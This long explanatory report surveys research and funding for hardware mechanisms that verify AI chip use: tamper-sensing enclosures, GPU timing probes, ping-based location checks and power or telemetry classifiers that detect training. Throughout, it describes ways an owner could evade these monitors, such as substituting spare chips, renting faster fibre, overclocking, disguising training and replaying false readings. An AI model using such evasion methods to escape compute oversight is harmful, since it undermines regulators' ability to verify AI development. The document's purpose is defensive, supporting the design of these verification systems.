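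Drilling through the mesh changes some of the capacitances, so the unit derives the wrong key and the firmware stays encrypted. A PUF in a chip's memory cells can also produce a key, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that it doesn't protect the rest of the chip against tampering. An attacker could drill elsewhere without changing the key.

The team made a set of envelopes and reported measurements from them. Immler and others later built a cover from standard flexible circuit boards, which removed the need for special manufacturing equipment.

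It is hard to decide how many wrong readings the error correction should tolerate. Suppose a mesh gives 128 readings, and its error correction can repair 10 wrong ones. If heat and ageing spoil 4 readings, the unit still produces the right key. If a drill spoils 20 more, the unit produces the wrong key, but a drill that spoils only 5 more goes undetected. Designers could raise the limit to 25 so that the envelope still works in a hotter device, but then the larger drill would go undetected too. Theorists are still working on such enclosures. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) cites at least eight works that Immler wrote or co-wrote.

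### What changes with a hot accelerator

Immler and colleagues designed the envelope for embedded devices, the small computers inside other equipment. Petrie and Aarne think designers would have to adapt existing PUF enclosures to an AI accelerator's shape and heat output.

By a rough calculation, a plastic film 0.1 millimetres thick directly between an H100's silicon and its heatsink would make the chip run more than 400 °C hotter. The chip's 700 watts would have to cross about 8 square centimetres of film, and ordinary plastic conducts only about 0.2 watts per metre per degree. If a copper plate inside the enclosure first spread the heat over 100 square centimetres, the same film would add about 35 °C. That is still a lot for a chip with little temperature to spare, but engineers might be able to design around it.

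Heat could also disturb the key. The unit measures the mesh at start-up, before the accelerator has warmed up, which helps. But large training runs often restart after hardware faults, when the enclosure would still be hot. The unit could wait for it to cool, which wastes expensive computing time, or correct its measurements for temperature, which requires a temperature sensor whose readings the owner can't falsify.

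Reuel and Bucknall, citing Obermaier and Immler's review, identify the fast connections between chips as a further difficulty. An accelerator needs many fast links to neighbouring chips, whereas a payment terminal needs only a few thin wires through its enclosure.

A PUF envelope also makes repairs harder. With a battery-backed box, an authorised technician can disarm the sensors, replace a part and load a new key. Cutting open a PUF envelope destroys the key, so somebody the regulator trusts would have to fit a new envelope and register the device again.

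As of December 2026, Oregon State does not appear to have published a test of such an envelope around an AI accelerator. If the grant went to Immler, it paid him to extend the 2018 work to a much more difficult object. This is an easy kind of recruitment because he wouldn't have had to change fields, and he could publish a good result at HOST or a similar venue without explaining much about AI governance.

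### The Worcester and Amherst study

In February 2026 Saleh Khalaj Monfared, Fatemeh Ganji and Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic and Daniel Holcomb of UMass Amherst posted *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, a preprint that reports measurements. The Fund had split its grant between the same two universities, with two-thirds (about $155,000) for Worcester and one-third (about $78,000) for Amherst. Holcomb had also attended the Center for AI Safety's workshop in August 2024. The paper is therefore probably linked to the grant, though the Fund's listing doesn't confirm it.

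The four researchers assume that the owner may have tampered with both the GPU and its host computer. The GPU's own readings then can't be trusted, so an outside challenger sends it work and times the responses. A GPU that is also running a language model takes longer to respond than one that is otherwise idle. The challenger doesn't need a trusted execution environment, trusted firmware or Nvidia's cooperation.

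The study tests four kinds of work, which use different parts of the GPU.

In a hash puzzle, the challenger sends a random number, and the GPU looks for a second number such that a hash of the two falls below a target. There is no known shortcut, so the GPU has to keep guessing. If each guess has a 1 in 8,192 chance of succeeding, the GPU needs 8,192 guesses on average. The hash function needs a lot of memory, which makes it harder to pass the puzzle to cheaper processors. The challenger sends a new random number after each solution so that the owner can't work out answers in advance.

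In a sequential delay function, the GPU squares a number, keeps the remainder after division by a large number *N*, and repeats the process with the result. With *N* = 35 and a starting number of 3, the sequence runs 3, 9, 11, 16. Each step needs the previous result, so extra processors can't speed up a single chain. The GPU also returns a short proof, which lets the challenger check the answer without repeating all the steps. Anyone who knows the prime factors of *N* could take a shortcut, so the GPU's owner must not know them.

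**Matrix multiplication.** Most of the work in a large AI model is matrix multiplication on a GPU's tensor cores, circuits built for that purpose. Here the GPU multiplies pairs of large matrices until the hash of a product falls below a target. To check a claimed product *C* = *AB*, the challenger picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. A wrong product passes a check at most half the time, so it passes five checks at most once in 32. For matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, five checks take about 2,000 times fewer multiplications than recomputing the product.

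These figures hold for exact arithmetic, but GPUs round their results, so the challenger must either allow small differences or set the puzzle in whole numbers. At four bytes per entry, the product also takes up 4.3 gigabytes, which is awkward to send across a network every few seconds.

To test memory residency, the challenger fills part of the GPU's memory with random data, which the owner can't compress. At an unpredictable moment, it requests a hash that depends on reading this data in a scattered order. If the owner has moved the data to the computer's main memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection and the hash arrives late.

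### When the challenger accepts an answer

For repeated puzzles, the challenger chooses a minimum rate, λ_min, in solutions per second, and accepts the GPU's behaviour if the average round time is at most 1/λ_min. If λ_min is 0.5, the limit is 2 seconds. Rounds of 1.1, 3.2, 0.6 and 2.3 seconds average 1.8 seconds, so the GPU passes. If another program slows the rounds to 2.0, 5.1, 1.2 and 3.7 seconds, the average is 3.0 seconds and the GPU fails.

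Four rounds are far too few for hash puzzles, because the time needed to solve one depends heavily on luck. Even over 20 rounds, an honest GPU working at exactly the minimum rate would fail this rule about 47% of the time. An appendix to the study gives a test that allows for luck. If the challenger accepts a 5% chance of failing that honest GPU, the 20 rounds may take 55.8 seconds in total instead of 40, plus an allowance for network delay. A GPU working at half the minimum rate would then pass about 7% of the time. More rounds would reduce both errors but take longer and use more power.

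Delay functions depend much less on luck. On Nvidia's T4, an older and smaller GPU, 256 parallel chains of about a million squarings took 5.216 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.018 seconds. Doubling the number of squarings raised the average to 10.278 seconds.

### What the measurements showed

The team used a T4 and an H100, and sent its challenges through Google's cloud network. It then ran language models of different sizes alongside the puzzles:

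| Language model on the same GPU | Memory used by the model | Delay function on a T4 | Matrix puzzle on an H100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 5.1 s | 2.3 s |
| TinyLlama | 2 GB | 6.9 s | 3.0 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 GB | 9.3 s | 3.8 s |
| Llama-2 | 12 GB | 6.0 s | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48 GB | not reported | 4.7 s |

Every model slowed the puzzles, and in the matrix test larger models slowed them more. In the delay-function test, however, the largest model, Llama-2, caused the smallest slowdown. The researchers explain that some models mainly use the tensor cores, while the squarings run on the GPU's general-purpose cores. A late answer therefore shows competition for a particular part of the chip and doesn't reveal the model's size. An owner who knew which probe was coming might choose work that interferes with it least, so it makes sense to mix the probes.

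The relative slowdowns for the matrix puzzle are still informative, but the absolute times are harder to interpret. At the difficulty setting in the table, the puzzle as defined should take about 1,000 multiplications. An H100 needs at least about 0.07 seconds for each multiplication of the stated size, so the average solve time should exceed a minute. Either the difficulty or the matrix size was probably defined differently in the experiment.

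The memory test gave the clearest separation. In 550 trials on an H100 with 60 gigabytes of challenge data, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the computer's main memory instead of the GPU's. The network delay, about 25 milliseconds, was too short to hide the difference. When the team also loaded the 48-gigabyte Qwen model, the model and challenge data together needed 108 gigabytes, but the GPU had only 96. Some of the challenge data spilled into main memory, and the answers slowed visibly.

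The memory test used almost no extra power and hardly slowed the language models, because it ran only at random intervals of up to two minutes. The other three probes ran continuously and had a noticeably larger effect on both power and speed. But the memory test reserves 60 of the GPU's 96 gigabytes all the time, which a company would be unlikely to accept during a permitted training run. The test looks better suited to chips that are supposed to stay idle or run only small models, since an owner who used the reserved memory for something else would risk getting caught at the next challenge.

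### Indicators, not proofs

Monfared, Ganji, Holcomb and Tajik present their results as statistical indicators, not as cryptographic proof of what a GPU computed. They didn't measure how often a complete system would wrongly flag an honest owner or miss a cheating one. They also leave open how an owner might adapt, how well the probes would work across many machines, and how much the timings might reveal about an honest owner's business.

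The most serious gap for a governance agreement is that the probes don't identify individual chips. The team proposes a fingerprint based on small rounding differences between types of GPU, which could expose an owner who sends the work to a different type but can't distinguish two H100s. An owner with a spare H100 could use it to answer the challenges while the registered one trained a model. The researchers consider this acceptable under their assumptions, but an inspector counting chips would not. The inspector could challenge every registered chip at once, so that none had time to answer for another, but an unregistered spare would still defeat the test.

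The tests also measured whether a GPU was running language models, not whether it was training them. A regulator could use a suspicious reading to choose which data centre to inspect, but would need other evidence to show that the owner had broken a limit on training.

The study is still good value for a small grant, if the grant paid for it. Renting two types of GPU is cheap, and no chipmaker had to help. The researchers also cite the governance literature, including the RAND and CNAS reports, the open-problems agenda and the flexHEG memo. Unlike the policy reports, the preprint gives other laboratories specific probes to defeat.

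### Tajik's earlier work on tamper detection

The probes were a change of subject for Tajik, whose group had mainly studied how a chip can detect tampering with the hardware around it. Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik (2023) described one method in *ImpedanceVerif*, published in the peer-reviewed journal linked to CHES. They wanted an alternative to tamper-proof enclosures, which are expensive to make.

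Their method measures the impedance of the network of wires and capacitors that brings power to the chip. Impedance is how strongly the network opposes an alternating current, and it varies with frequency. The chip draws current in a rapid on-off pattern, records the small changes this causes in its own supply voltage, and repeats the measurement at many frequencies. Low frequencies mostly reveal changes to the circuit board, and high frequencies reveal changes to the package and the chip.

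A verifier compares the results with a recording from when the device was known to be intact. Mosavirik and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one set of readings has to move to match another. If tampering raised every reading by 3 units, the distance would be 3. In tests on FPGAs, the method detected slight polishing of a chip's package and a probe held near the chip without touching it, according to the abstract published by IACR (2022), a cryptology research association.

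Monfared also co-wrote *Silicon Echoes*, which appeared in the same journal in 2023 and used impedance to look for hardware Trojans, malicious circuits added to a chip.

The group's next step is particularly relevant to AI accelerators. In many modern packages, the back of the silicon faces upwards under the cooling parts, and an attacker who removes them can aim a laser or a camera at the circuits. In *BackMon*, Mosavirik and Tajik (2024) detected this removal at several temperatures on a 16-nanometre AMD chip. They explain that the fan and heat spreader affect the chip's impedance even though no wire connects them to its power supply. An accelerator could therefore use its heatsink as part of a tamper sensor, without any plastic film in the path of the heat. *BackMon* appeared at the ASHES workshop in October 2024, the month of the flexHEG application deadline, so the grant can't have paid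 for the experiments.

*ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) extended the method to packages that combine several pieces of silicon, as AI accelerators usually do. One trusted piece checks its neighbours and the layer that connects them. The prototype had 32 blocks, each with a circuit that draws current and a sensor that measures voltage. For each check, the verifier randomly selects blocks and frequencies, so an attacker can't simply replay an old answer. Choosing 3 current sources and 4 sensors already gives about 178 million combinations, but the verifier can use only those it recorded while the device was intact.

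Monfared and colleagues tested this on an FPGA and detected both added Trojans and tampering with the connecting layer. They were concerned with untrustworthy suppliers, not with an owner breaking a treaty. They posted the paper in April 2025, and *Sensors*, a peer-reviewed journal outside the main hardware-security venues, published it that August. The dates make some flexHEG funding possible, but there is no confirmed link.

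All these prototypes ran on FPGAs. Doing the same on an Nvidia GPU would require the chipmaker to build in the measuring circuits and record each chip's normal impedance at the factory. The timing probes need only software, which may be why the group could start working on governance so quickly.

This tamper research would probably have continued without governance funders. In May 2024, four months before the flexHEG deadline, the National Science Foundation gave Tajik $594,081 to develop ways to monitor and protect chips (WPI, *Safer Computing*, 2024). That is nearly four times Worcester's share of the flexHEG grant. In September 2026 the foundation also gave Ganji $624,083 for a five-year project on weaknesses in AI accelerators, aimed at protecting privacy on devices such as wearable health monitors (WPI, 2026). The skills are close to those HEM work requires, but a governance funder who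 wants more of her time now has to compete with a grant more than twice the size of the joint Worcester and Amherst award.

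## Longview Philanthropy's 2025 call for hardware-enabled mechanisms

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had offered money for one ambitious design. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, offered money for hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) in general. Longview expected to award between $2 million and $10 million, according to its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, and took applications until 6 June 2025.

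The first application was limited to 300 words, and Longview advised spending less than an hour on it. By comparison, the project description in a standard National Science Foundation proposal can run to 15 pages. Applicants didn't need a finished plan, because Longview offered to help strong candidates develop one and find collaborators. A specialist in tamper sensors who knew little about export controls could expect to hear within a month whether an idea was worth pursuing.

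Longview wanted to fund five kinds of work:

1. Designs and prototypes of HEMs. The priorities were location verification, offline licensing, limits on how fast data can leave a server, and sensors that identify workloads from physical signals such as power draw.
2. Enclosures that owners could fit to leading Nvidia GPUs they already have, with little loss of performance.
3. Adversarial testing, in which specialists try to break both existing security features and new mechanisms.
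4. A focused research organisation, with full-time staff, that would produce working flexHEGs within two to three years.
5. Workshops and conferences for people from hardware security, cryptography, machine learning, AI safety and government.

The limit on outgoing data would make it harder to steal a model. If the weights take up 500 gigabytes, a 400-gigabit-per-second network link can send them out in 10 seconds. At 1 megabyte per second, the theft would take almost six days, while ordinary text answers would still get through. Such a limit is easy to set in software, but Longview wanted one that an insider with privileged access couldn't switch off. It suggested competitions between teams that build limiters and teams that attack them.

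The research organisation alone could have received a first grant of $2 million to $10 million, the same range as the total funding for the call. Longview would then have needed more money or had little left for anyone else.

Longview Philanthropy advertised the call on LessWrong and on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the post was titled *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms HEMs*. People interested in AI risk read both sites, but few hardware-security researchers are likely to. Longview may also have written to laboratories directly, which would leave no public trace.

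### From an export rule to a ping time

Longview gave engineers a measurable target for one governance aim, enforcing export controls. It asked for a prototype that would run on leading Nvidia GPUs, locate a chip to within about 100 to 500 kilometres, resist sophisticated spoofing and work across many data centres.

For locating AI chips, Longview preferred ping times to GPS, whose signals an owner can fake fairly easily. A ping is a short message that a server sends to time the reply. Longview drew here on *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), a review of the options by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

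Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply comes back after 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 kilometres per millisecond, so an owner with a direct microwave link could be somewhat farther away:

| Round trip | Greatest distance through fibre | Greatest distance at the speed of light |
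|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |

Whether 500 kilometres is precise enough depends on the location. A circle of that size around Singapore doesn't come near China, but one around Hanoi would cross the Chinese border, which is less than 200 kilometres away. A second server can narrow the area. If two servers are 800 kilometres apart and each gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be where their circles overlap, an area 200 kilometres wide and 600 kilometres long. Some imprecision is also useful, because Longview wanted inspectors to learn which country a chip was in without learning its exact address.

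Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, which enlarges the circle in which a chip could be. In *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a LessWrong writer in British Columbia timed replies from nearby cloud data centres in September 2024. The slower replies allowed for a distance that stretched across the Pacific. The writer's formula used the full round-trip time instead of half, so the correct limit was half as large, but still too large to be much use to a regulator.

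Engineers can get a tighter estimate by measuring how long replies usually take from known places. If replies usually take twice as long as the fibre limit implies, the system would estimate that a chip replying in 5 milliseconds is 250 kilometres away. But this estimate is easier to cheat than the physical limit. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner could rent unused "dark" fibre to get a faster route than normal traffic has, so a chip 500 kilometres away could seem to be only 250 kilometres away. The researchers worry less about slower replies, because a regulator can treat any chip that might be in a forbidden country as if it were there.

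O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker could also target the landmark servers by flooding them with traffic or tampering with their clocks, and that a cooperative internet provider would make cheating easier. They recommend having many well-protected servers that repeat the measurements, and mention a protocol that still works if an attacker controls some of them.

### What the existing prototype left open

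When Longview opened its call, a first prototype already existed, and Longview offered to put applicants in touch with the developers. It wanted the delay in the server's reply reduced, for example to under 5 milliseconds. That delay includes the server's processing time as well as the signal's travel time. If the server takes 4 milliseconds to sign its reply, only 1 millisecond is left for travel, so the chip would have to be within 100 kilometres of a landmark to answer in 5. An inspector could subtract the usual 4 milliseconds, but an owner who found a way to sign in 1 could then keep the chip 300 kilometres farther from the landmark than it appeared to be.

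The prototype also relied on the server's main processor (CPU), which connects the GPU to the network. An owner who controlled the CPU might leave it near the landmark to answer pings and move the GPU elsewhere. Longview suggested signing the reply in Nvidia's hardware, or setting up an encrypted channel between the GPU and the landmark so the CPU could only relay messages.

Nobody had yet tested whether an attacker could extract the signing key, or how accurate the estimates remained when an owner manipulated the timing. Hardware-security researchers are most needed for work on the key. The rest is largely network engineering, and a lab that specialises in side channels has no particular advantage in running servers around the world.

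### What the criteria meant for a university group

Several of Longview's criteria suited academics. It accepted applicants from every country and type of organisation, and gave priority to teams with expertise in fields such as hardware security. It also strongly preferred projects that would release their results openly, and professors need to publish anyway.

Adversarial testing was probably the part of the call that best suited hardware-security researchers. Longview was especially interested in flaws that no update can fix, such as a weakness in the circuits that store an H100's keys or check its start-up software. A successful attack could also make a strong paper, as with the prize that CNAS had proposed. Tests of new mechanisms would take longer to arrange, because Longview required the attackers to work closely with the developers.

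Longview also defined the attacker more clearly than the open-problems agenda had. It used CNAS's three classes of attacker and concentrated on those who cheat covertly. It thought that ordinary companies could be checked without HEMs, and that openly hostile states would probably succeed in tampering with the mechanisms. Applicants had to name the class they were defending against, but Longview didn't specify the attacker's budget or equipment.

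The requirement to work on current Nvidia hardware was harder to meet. Nvidia controls its GPUs' firmware, so an outside group can't simply add a licence check. Tajik's impedance sensors were also a poor fit because a chipmaker would have to build them in, and Longview preferred firmware updates and parts that owners could add later. Longview also wanted designs that could scale to clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, but a university lab may have only a few.

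Immler's kind of enclosure suited the call better, because an outside group can build one without changing the chip. Longview did not specify whether the enclosure should surround one chip, a circuit board, a tray or a whole rack, and it asked applicants to consider both air and liquid cooling. It also welcomed proposals to plan a much larger programme, such as one at DARPA, and a professor could write that kind of plan without building anything.

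Longview gave priority to mechanisms that could be in use within one to five years. A doctoral student who started in 2025 might not finish until 2030 but can publish useful results along the way, so this timeline doesn't rule out academic work.

Every applicant also needed a concrete plan for influencing industry. Longview accepted four routes: building something that could be used soon, demonstrating that an idea works, answering a technical question for later developers, or writing protocols for software that uses HEMs. Demonstrating ideas and answering technical questions are normal academic work, but a professor can't promise that Nvidia will notice the results.

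A funder and an academic would have different needs from the location prototype. O'Gara and colleagues cite methods dating back to 2001 for locating devices by network delay, so a reliable version for GPUs could be valuable to a regulator without being new enough for a leading conference. A way to extract the GPU's key, or to stop the CPU from cheating, would have a better chance of acceptance. A sensible project might have paid engineers to handle the servers and given those two problems to a university. Longview's offer to match collaborators made this possible.

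### Open Philanthropy's more general call

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, took a broader approach. Its *Request for proposals* on AI governance covered technical governance, government policy, the policies of AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. Under technical governance, Open Philanthropy mentioned the governance of computing power and the security of model weights, and gave CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* as an example of research it might support.

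Open Philanthropy's call had advantages for a university. It had no fixed deadline, and Open Philanthropy preferred researchers who worked with established institutions. A first grant would typically be $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, enough for a small research group. The joint Worcester and Amherst grant from the flexHEG round totaled $233,000, which would have been near the bottom of that range. Open Philanthropy suggested that people with smaller projects try other funders, including Longview.

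But Open Philanthropy left hardware researchers to find their own research question, without specifying a distance to measure or a chip to attack. Its main criteria included a plausible strategy for reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and it advised that familiarity with its general view of AI would probably help. Someone already working in AI governance could describe such a strategy quickly, but a side-channel specialist would need to do a good deal of reading first. This makes Longview's list of engineering problems the better recruiting tool.

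Open Philanthropy gave Longview $15,961,273 in general support in October 2024, though that doesn't show which donors paid for the HEM awards.

### Who received the money

As of December 2026, Longview Philanthropy has not published a list of awards from the call. In August 2026, the request was still on its website, marked as closed, with no results. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, named every recipient and amount.

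Longview probably did fund some projects through the call. In *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, it wrote that it had directed more than $50 million in 2025 to over 50 projects of all kinds, and that its AI team had "helped catalyze" HEMs as a field. The money may have come from a private fund described in Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. That fund supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, but Longview offers the report on its grants only to people considering a donation of more than $100,000. The contact for enquiries is Aidan O'Gara, joint first author of the 2025 paper on HEMs, so academics who had worked on that paper would have known whom to ask.

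Without a list of funded projects, nobody outside Longview can tell whether it spent even the $2 million minimum, how much went to universities, or whether the short application attracted anyone new to the field. Nor can they tell whether the call worked better than the flexHEG round. A lack of papers thanking Longview wouldn't be evidence that the call failed, because the funded work may be unfinished.

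The timing makes that quite likely. Someone who applied on the last day could expect a reply by early July 2025. If the full application took a month to write, a decision might have come in early November. A project approved then would have had about 13 months by December 2026, or less if the group first had to hire a student. Preprints could reasonably have appeared by now, but a lack of papers at archival venues would mean little.

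### Location checks since the call

The most important development came from Nvidia. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the company had privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from its communication delay with Nvidia's servers. The software uses the GPU's confidential-computing features and was due to appear first on Blackwell chips. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* reported that Nvidia planned to make the software open source so outside researchers could look for flaws.

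But customers choose whether to install the software, and a smuggler presumably wouldn't. There is no sign that Longview was involved with the software. Nvidia already had the access to firmware and keys that outside applicants lacked, and Congress was considering the Chip Security Act.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, September 2026) still described the independent H100 prototype as "rudimentary". Using Brass and Aarne's estimates, it put the cost of firmware development at under $1 million and the cost of a landmark server network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Longview's budget could therefore have covered the firmware and perhaps a small network for a year.

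They also give a good example of why a signed reply is useful. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included showing inspectors non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers. A replica can't answer a ping with the missing chip's key, but a real chip stored in a warehouse can't answer either, so the method can't detect a diversion until the chips should be running.

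*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) addresses the threat of key extraction that Longview had raised. It proposes identifying a GPU by its manufacturing variations instead of a stored key. Wayne Tee did the work on a fellowship at Pivotal Research, and Jonathan Happel is at TamperSec. They presented the paper at the ICML workshop in Seoul.

In the test, many parts of the GPU try to add 1 to the same counter at once, and each records the number it finds there. The order in which they reach the counter differs slightly from chip to chip, so the recorded numbers serve as a fingerprint. If three parts record 0, 2 and 1 on one GPU and 1, 0 and 2 on another, the differences are 1, 2 and 1, which add up to a distance of 4 between the fingerprints. The server compares a new fingerprint with those it recorded before the chip was sold and picks the closest. For each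 test, the server sends a new random seed that changes which parts use the counter and when, so the owner can't reuse an old answer.

Tee and Happel rented 24 of Nvidia's H200 GPUs and ran the test 10 times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. This is promising for a small trial, but a regulator would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips, including after years of use and at different temperatures.

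Timing is a bigger problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and Tee and Happel acknowledge that an owner could hide extra signal travel time in any variation between runs, or overclock the GPU to finish sooner. Finishing 1% sooner would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel through fibre to a chip 2,900 kilometres farther away and back. The fingerprint may already be useful for checking a chip's identity, but locating the chip to within 500 kilometres would need a far quicker or steadier test.

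*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) combines ping times with another physical fingerprint, for rented GPUs that don't offer attestation. The method located a B200 to within 79 kilometres and a V100, an older Nvidia chip that had no landmark as close, to within 298 kilometres. Both results are as accurate as Longview had asked for. But they depend on a reasonably cooperative host, since an owner can refuse to run the test or delay the replies. No public record connects this study to Longview either.

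Most of the adversarial testing that Longview wanted has yet to happen. Lucid Computing, which is developing location checks, announced an 18-month project in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, using two servers with eight H100s each. Lucid will build the system, and a government-funded research institute will attack it. The institute will choose its attacks without showing Lucid the plan, and both have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. The attackers will try to replace firmware, forge attestations and falsify power readings, among other things. One of the project's targets is to detect when the GPUs are moved without authorisation.

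Lucid has also offered research projects through the MATS fellowship. The suggested topics in MATS's *Lucid Computing* include location proofs under real network conditions and what someone with physical access can do to a supposedly secure machine. A fellow could therefore work on the same questions as those in Longview's call, with or without Longview's funding.

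## Governance researchers who ran hardware experiments themselves

Longview had asked for sensors that identify a chip's workload from physical signals such as power draw. In 2026 two pairs of researchers published experiments on this problem, and both studies came out of AI governance organisations. Both pairs wanted to distinguish training from inference, because many proposed agreements would restrict training but leave companies free to run finished models.

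### Training detected from a GPU's own readings

Robi Rahman of MIRI and Sabiha Tajdari of the University of Virginia tested whether telemetry from an Nvidia GPU, read once a second, reveals that the GPU is training a model. The telemetry consists of nine measurements that the GPU can report at any time, including power draw, temperature, memory use and traffic to and from the host computer. Reading them doesn't require access to the model or its data and doesn't noticeably slow the GPU. By contrast, an earlier system called WAVE relied on a debugging tool that made programs take 13 to 54 times as long.

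The data come from 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. The GPU trained a model in 867 of the runs, and 421 of these included an attempt to disguise the training. Another 352 runs were inference, and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total. That would cost less than $500 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour, so the researchers' time must have been the main expense.

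Rahman and Tajdari cut the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features of each. Some features are simple, such as average power. Others measure rhythm, because training repeats the same cycle of work and the power tends to rise and fall with it. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies each window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features to reach a classification, and the most common result is used.

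The classifier was right about 98.2% of the time, but it wrongly flagged about 3% of the windows that contained no training. Ignoring brief alarms wouldn't get rid of all these errors, because a permitted program that resembled training would keep setting off alarms. The classifier worked well on new hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari left one type of GPU out of the data it learned from, it still classified at least 99% of that GPU's work correctly.

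Disguised training was harder to catch. In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises and then trained the classifier on them. By the end, it caught every kind of disguise it had been trained on. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they left each of the 20 kinds out of its training data in turn and tested it on that kind. It caught 92.2% on average, or 95.2% excluding the two kinds whose designers had studied the classifier. The worst result, 42.6%, was for one of those two.

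An opponent who has studied the classifier may be a more ordinary problem than Rahman and Tajdari suggest. They treat it as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator, but rival governments would probably both insist on examining a classifier before accepting its results. Designers should therefore assume that the owner knows how it works.

Training on several GPUs was easier to detect because communication between the chips reveals it. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised multi-GPU training. This is encouraging, since frontier training needs thousands of chips, but the largest test used eight chips in one server.

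Rahman and Tajdari also argue that physics gives the inspector an advantage, because training uses about three times as much energy as inference for each token (a word or part of a word). Training involves running the model and then working out how to adjust its weights, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as running it. But power readings alone don't show how many tokens the GPU has processed, and inference on 3 million tokens uses about as much energy as training on 1 million. The inspector would therefore need an independent count of the tokens to tell training from inference by total energy.

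All these results assume the readings are genuine. Software on the host computer collects them, and an owner who controls that computer could invent readings or replay a recording of permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections an inspector would need. The owner must not be able to alter the path from the counters to the monitoring program. The readings need signatures tied to a fresh random number, so that old recordings fail the inspector's check. The monitoring program needs secure boot, so that the owner can't replace it with one that classifies every workload as inference.

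They didn't build any of these protections, and they describe their result as moving governance "from the ML problem to the hardware security problem". A cloud company has less need of the protections, because it controls the host computer and its customers don't. It could use such a classifier to check on customers without waiting for new hardware. The Worcester and Amherst timing probes, by contrast, don't use the GPU's own readings at all.

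A small side experiment suggests another way to catch false readings. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 programs on a desktop computer and compared the GPU's reported power with the readings of a smart plug at the wall. In ordinary use, power at the wall rose by about 0.97 watts for each extra watt the GPU reported. Some of the disguises kept the main processor so busy that the rest of the computer drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work. The GPU's telemetry did not include this extra power, but a cheap meter outside the machine measured it.

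The study is a workshop paper, which Rahman and Tajdari presented at the ICML governance workshop in Seoul.

### A current probe on one H200

Gargiulo and Kulp put the sensor outside the owner's control. They clamped a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses changes in the magnetic field around a wire, over the cables that supply power to an Nvidia H200. They took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. In the same five seconds, telemetry would give five readings of each of its nine signals. But the probe measures only current, and it can't sense a steady current, so the detector has to rely on changes in the current.

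Of the 930 ordinary recordings, or traces, 680 come from 17 language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded ten runs of inference and ten runs of each of three kinds of training for each model. The remaining 250 traces come from 25 other tasks, such as sorting numbers, copying memory or leaving the GPU idle.

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass the model makes predictions, and in the backward pass the GPU computes how each weight should change to improve them. The optimizer update then changes the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass.

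The optimizer update revealed that training was under way. It probably spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory and does little arithmetic, so the current drops briefly and varies in a recognisable way.

Like Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp used a random forest, with 30 features of each trace. It distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, compared with 55% for labelling every trace "training". They tested it on language models whose traces were not in its training data, so it can't simply have memorised each model's trace.

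Almost all the power in the signal from AI work lay below 20 kilohertz. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, accuracy was still about 95%. A slower, cheaper sensor might therefore be enough, and it would probably expose fewer trade secrets.

Gargiulo and Kulp then treated the GPU's owner as an opponent who reshapes training so that it looks like inference. They recorded 680 more traces, with ten for each model under each of four disguises. The table gives the share of training that the detector caught, as 95% confidence intervals across the 17 models:

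| What the GPU was doing | Detector that had seen no disguises | Detector that had seen other disguises |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training without a disguise | 94–100% | 100% |
| Training under the three easier disguises | 74–100% | 99–100% |
| Training under the hardest disguise | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The disguise that was hardest to detect left only a brief sign of training in each trace. The detector calculates its features over the full five seconds, so a short drop in current hardly affects them. The added rule searches for the drop directly by comparing the current's lowest point with its typical level. If the current usually varies by 10 units and this variation falls to 3, the drop has a depth of 0.7, close to the typical value for this disguise. The rule also checks the signal's frequencies at that moment to avoid classifying an idle GPU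 as one that is updating weights.

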